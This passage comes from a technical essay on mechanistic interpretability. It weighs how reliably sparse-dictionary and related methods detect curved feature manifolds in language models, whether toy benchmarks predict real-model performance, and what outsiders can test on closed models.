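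Searching more candidates also produces more false findings. Suppose a method wrongly reports a shape in one of every 1,000 groups of atoms. A search through 512 groups, as in Levinson's work on Gemma, would produce at least one false finding about 40% of the time. If the 10 million atoms of the Haiku crosscoder fell into groups of ten, there would be a million groups and about 1,000 false findings. A toy test with a few hundred groups is unlikely to reveal an error rate this low.

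**Factors active at once.** Most benchmarks assume that each factor is rare, because dictionary methods rely on sparsity to separate factors. The character count doesn't fit this assumption, since nearly every token in a line has one. Gurnee and colleagues describe its subspace as densely active and therefore less likely to share dimensions with other features. A large model probably contains some factors that are nearly always present and many that are rare. Levinson's toy network doesn't test this mixture because its five processes were always present, and the benchmarks of Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues don't because their factors were sparse.

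**Correlation.** Most benchmarks with manifolds sample their factors independently. According to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, however, correlations shape the representation, and the months stay arranged in a ring because many other words also follow the seasons. A method that groups atoms by how often they fire together might therefore merge the months with seasonal concepts such as snow and harvests, and a benchmark with independent factors doesn't test for this error.

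Atoms that respond to several things made regrouping unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and also appeared in Levinson's toy network. Toys can therefore reproduce this problem, but a benchmark of isolated manifolds will not. In Haiku, the ten counting atoms had clean ranges, but the researchers had picked them for that property by searching the whole dictionary for atoms whose average strength varied smoothly with the count.

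**Labels.** None of the three studies of pretrained models above found its shape without labels. Zhou and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, arranged the data by number before looking for waves. Gurnee and colleagues came closer. They first tried probes and interventions, without much success, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or at which tokens. For example, it represents the line width only at line breaks. They identified these quantities with the help of the crosscoder's atoms, which were learned without labels. But at first they saw only dozens of atoms that vaguely concerned line breaks, and the differences became clear when they ran the model on text with known line widths. To draw the curve, they averaged the activations for each value of the true count.

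Gurnee and colleagues thus got the idea of what to look for from the unlabelled dictionary, then used labels to find the shape. They call their result an existence proof more than a general recipe, and they ask for unsupervised methods for detecting manifolds. They add that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that can't be reduced to a number.

Researchers have found the same shapes across a moderate range of model sizes. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-2-XL, in Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and in GPT-J, and the helix also appears in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest open-weight models have more than 100 times as many parameters as the language models on which researchers have tried blind methods. Many of these larger models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so the same concept might take a different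 form depending on which parameters are used. Nobody has shown that this happens to manifolds, but researchers could not detect it in small toys or in Llama-3.1-8B.

Larger dictionaries also make some methods impractical. The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues use to regroup atoms has one coupling for every pair of atoms. It needs about 131,000 couplings for the 512 atoms in their synthetic test, 537 million for the 32,768 atoms they used on Llama, and would need 50 trillion for 10 million atoms. Limiting the model to pairs that sometimes fire together would reduce the number of couplings, but would discard the pairs that never do, which reveal a shattered manifold.

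### Is a toy test a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that toy tests are informative even though real models are more complicated. In their benchmark, the linear assumption behind SAEs holds by construction, the features are known, and training data are unlimited. They say an SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. On this view, a method that fails a toy test should not be trusted on real models, but passing is only weak evidence that it will work there.

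Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the argument by pointing to similarities between their results and those on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their atoms but reconstruct poorly, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and SAEs are worse than probes at detecting features. They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. This is some of the most direct evidence for the second claim, but it is limited because researchers already knew the results on language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included hierarchy and correlation because these were known to cause trouble. Predicting the ranking of a new design before anyone has tried it on a language model would be a harder test. All the planted features are also directions, so the agreement isn't evidence about curves.

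The argument works only if the toy is easier than the real model in every respect that matters to the method, and toys can be harder. In the hollow-sphere experiments of Michaud and colleagues, SAEs tiled the sphere heavily when all points were the same distance from the centre, but not when the distance varied, which the researchers consider more realistic. Someone who had tested only a fixed radius would have judged SAEs too harshly. The stable tiling in Haiku also suggests that this judgement would be too harsh.

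Random placement can have the same effect. Benchmarks usually give each factor a random orientation, whereas training can arrange factors in ways that help the network's computation. Haiku's late layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, and a researcher can more easily tell the two quantities apart. A method that fails on randomly overlapping subspaces might still succeed on nearly perpendicular ones.

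Toy models can also differ from language models in ways that affect how well a method works. The mixture of factor analysers failed on planted sums but did well at locating variables in language models, so its failure shows only that it does not separate summed factors.

The lower-bound argument is therefore strongest when the toy satisfies the method's own assumptions and the method fails at what its users claim it can do. SynthSAEBench meets both conditions for SAEs and directions. The argument is weaker when the failure depends on a detail of the toy that a real model may not share, such as a fixed radius or a random orientation. It then makes sense to change the detail and repeat the test, as Michaud and colleagues did with the radius.

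### What outsiders can and cannot test

Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can see only their outputs. Zhou and colleagues could therefore examine only the wrong answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. GPT-J's errors had a similar pattern, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that the closed models use similar waves. But a model that added digit by digit and sometimes dropped a carry would make the same errors, so outputs alone cannot show whether a model represents the ten digits as a ring or separately.

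The same limit applies to the counting curve. Without Haiku's activations, outsiders cannot repeat the PCA or the interventions, look for counting atoms that the researchers missed, or run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. With access to the model's predictions, they could still test some consequences of the account. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. When they inserted it into ordinary text, the model often failed to predict the line break, while most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. Reproducing this result would support the account of the attention heads but would not show that the count lies on a curve.

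Outside researchers can inspect open-weight models, but large ones still take a lot of storage and computation to study. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while one with 8 billion takes up 16 gigabytes. A researcher would also have to collect activations and train a dictionary on them. A smaller model may be enough to start studying line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of how two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, handle the same task, so outsiders can look for the curve in those models.

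A researcher with access to a large model's activations could also add a synthetic ring to them and check whether a blind method finds it. The right answer would be known, as in a toy model, but the background would have the true number of factors, with their real correlations and strengths. Running the same search without the added ring would give the false-alarm rate for that ring. The test would not show whether the model's own manifolds are as easy to find as the planted one.
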